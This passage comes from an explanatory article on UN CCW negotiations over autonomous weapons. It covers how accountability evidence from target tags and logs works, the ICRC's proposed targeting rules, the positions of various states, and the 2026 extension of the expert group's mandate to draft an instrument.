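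That test works well for a tagged target, because a person held a belief about that object and investigators can ask whether it was reasonable. If a weapon finds its own target and hits the wrong lorry, no one held a belief about that lorry, so investigators have to ask what the commander could reasonably have expected of the weapon in that area. To answer that, they need test results, the target profile and a record of what the sensors detected. The 2023 US directive calls for technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, a requirement that Scharre links to the rise of deep learning.

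A tag is useful as evidence only if the record shows what the person knew. An investigator can reconstruct the decision from an entry with an image, a time and a name. A log that shows only a button press identifies someone to blame without showing whether that person had a real chance to notice a mistake.

### Stricter rules, looser rules and two more years

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding two rules, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a limit on all others to targets that are military objectives by nature. The second rule was in the December 2025 draft but not in the Chair's later draft. Together, the rules would allow Harpy to attack radars but forbid the quadcopters that reportedly attacked everything they found near Chasiv Yar. They wouldn't apply when a pilot locks a drone onto a soldier on live video,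 because that weapon falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A drone could therefore still finish an attack on a person by itself, as long as someone had chosen that person first.

Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft or something stronger, and in particular to keep its paragraph on the human role. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Switzerland and Austria called the revised draft a minimum. Austria regretted that the Chair had removed a paragraph covering manufacturing and other matters. The Chair had explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

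Other governments wanted less. In an earlier round, the United States had objected that "human control" was a new term and not a requirement of existing law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It also argued that states understand the term differently, and preferred to spell out existing duties and the measures that help people meet them. The complaint is reasonable, since the term could describe both an hour of watching a target and a two-second approval. But existing duties are also open to dispute, as the disagreement between Sari and the ICRC shows.

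Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It told the experts that the text creates no new legal obligations, that references to human judgment and control should not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the work should not become a step toward a binding treaty. Read this way, the text would allow a drone to continue alone after a lock, among many other things.

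Support for a treaty has nevertheless grown. In September 2025, 42 countries backed the Chair's draft as a basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the adopted report didn't reflect all the progress in the talks but was enough to start negotiating.

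In November 2026, the convention's Review Conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. By then Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, led the push. But the convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States will decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting ends.
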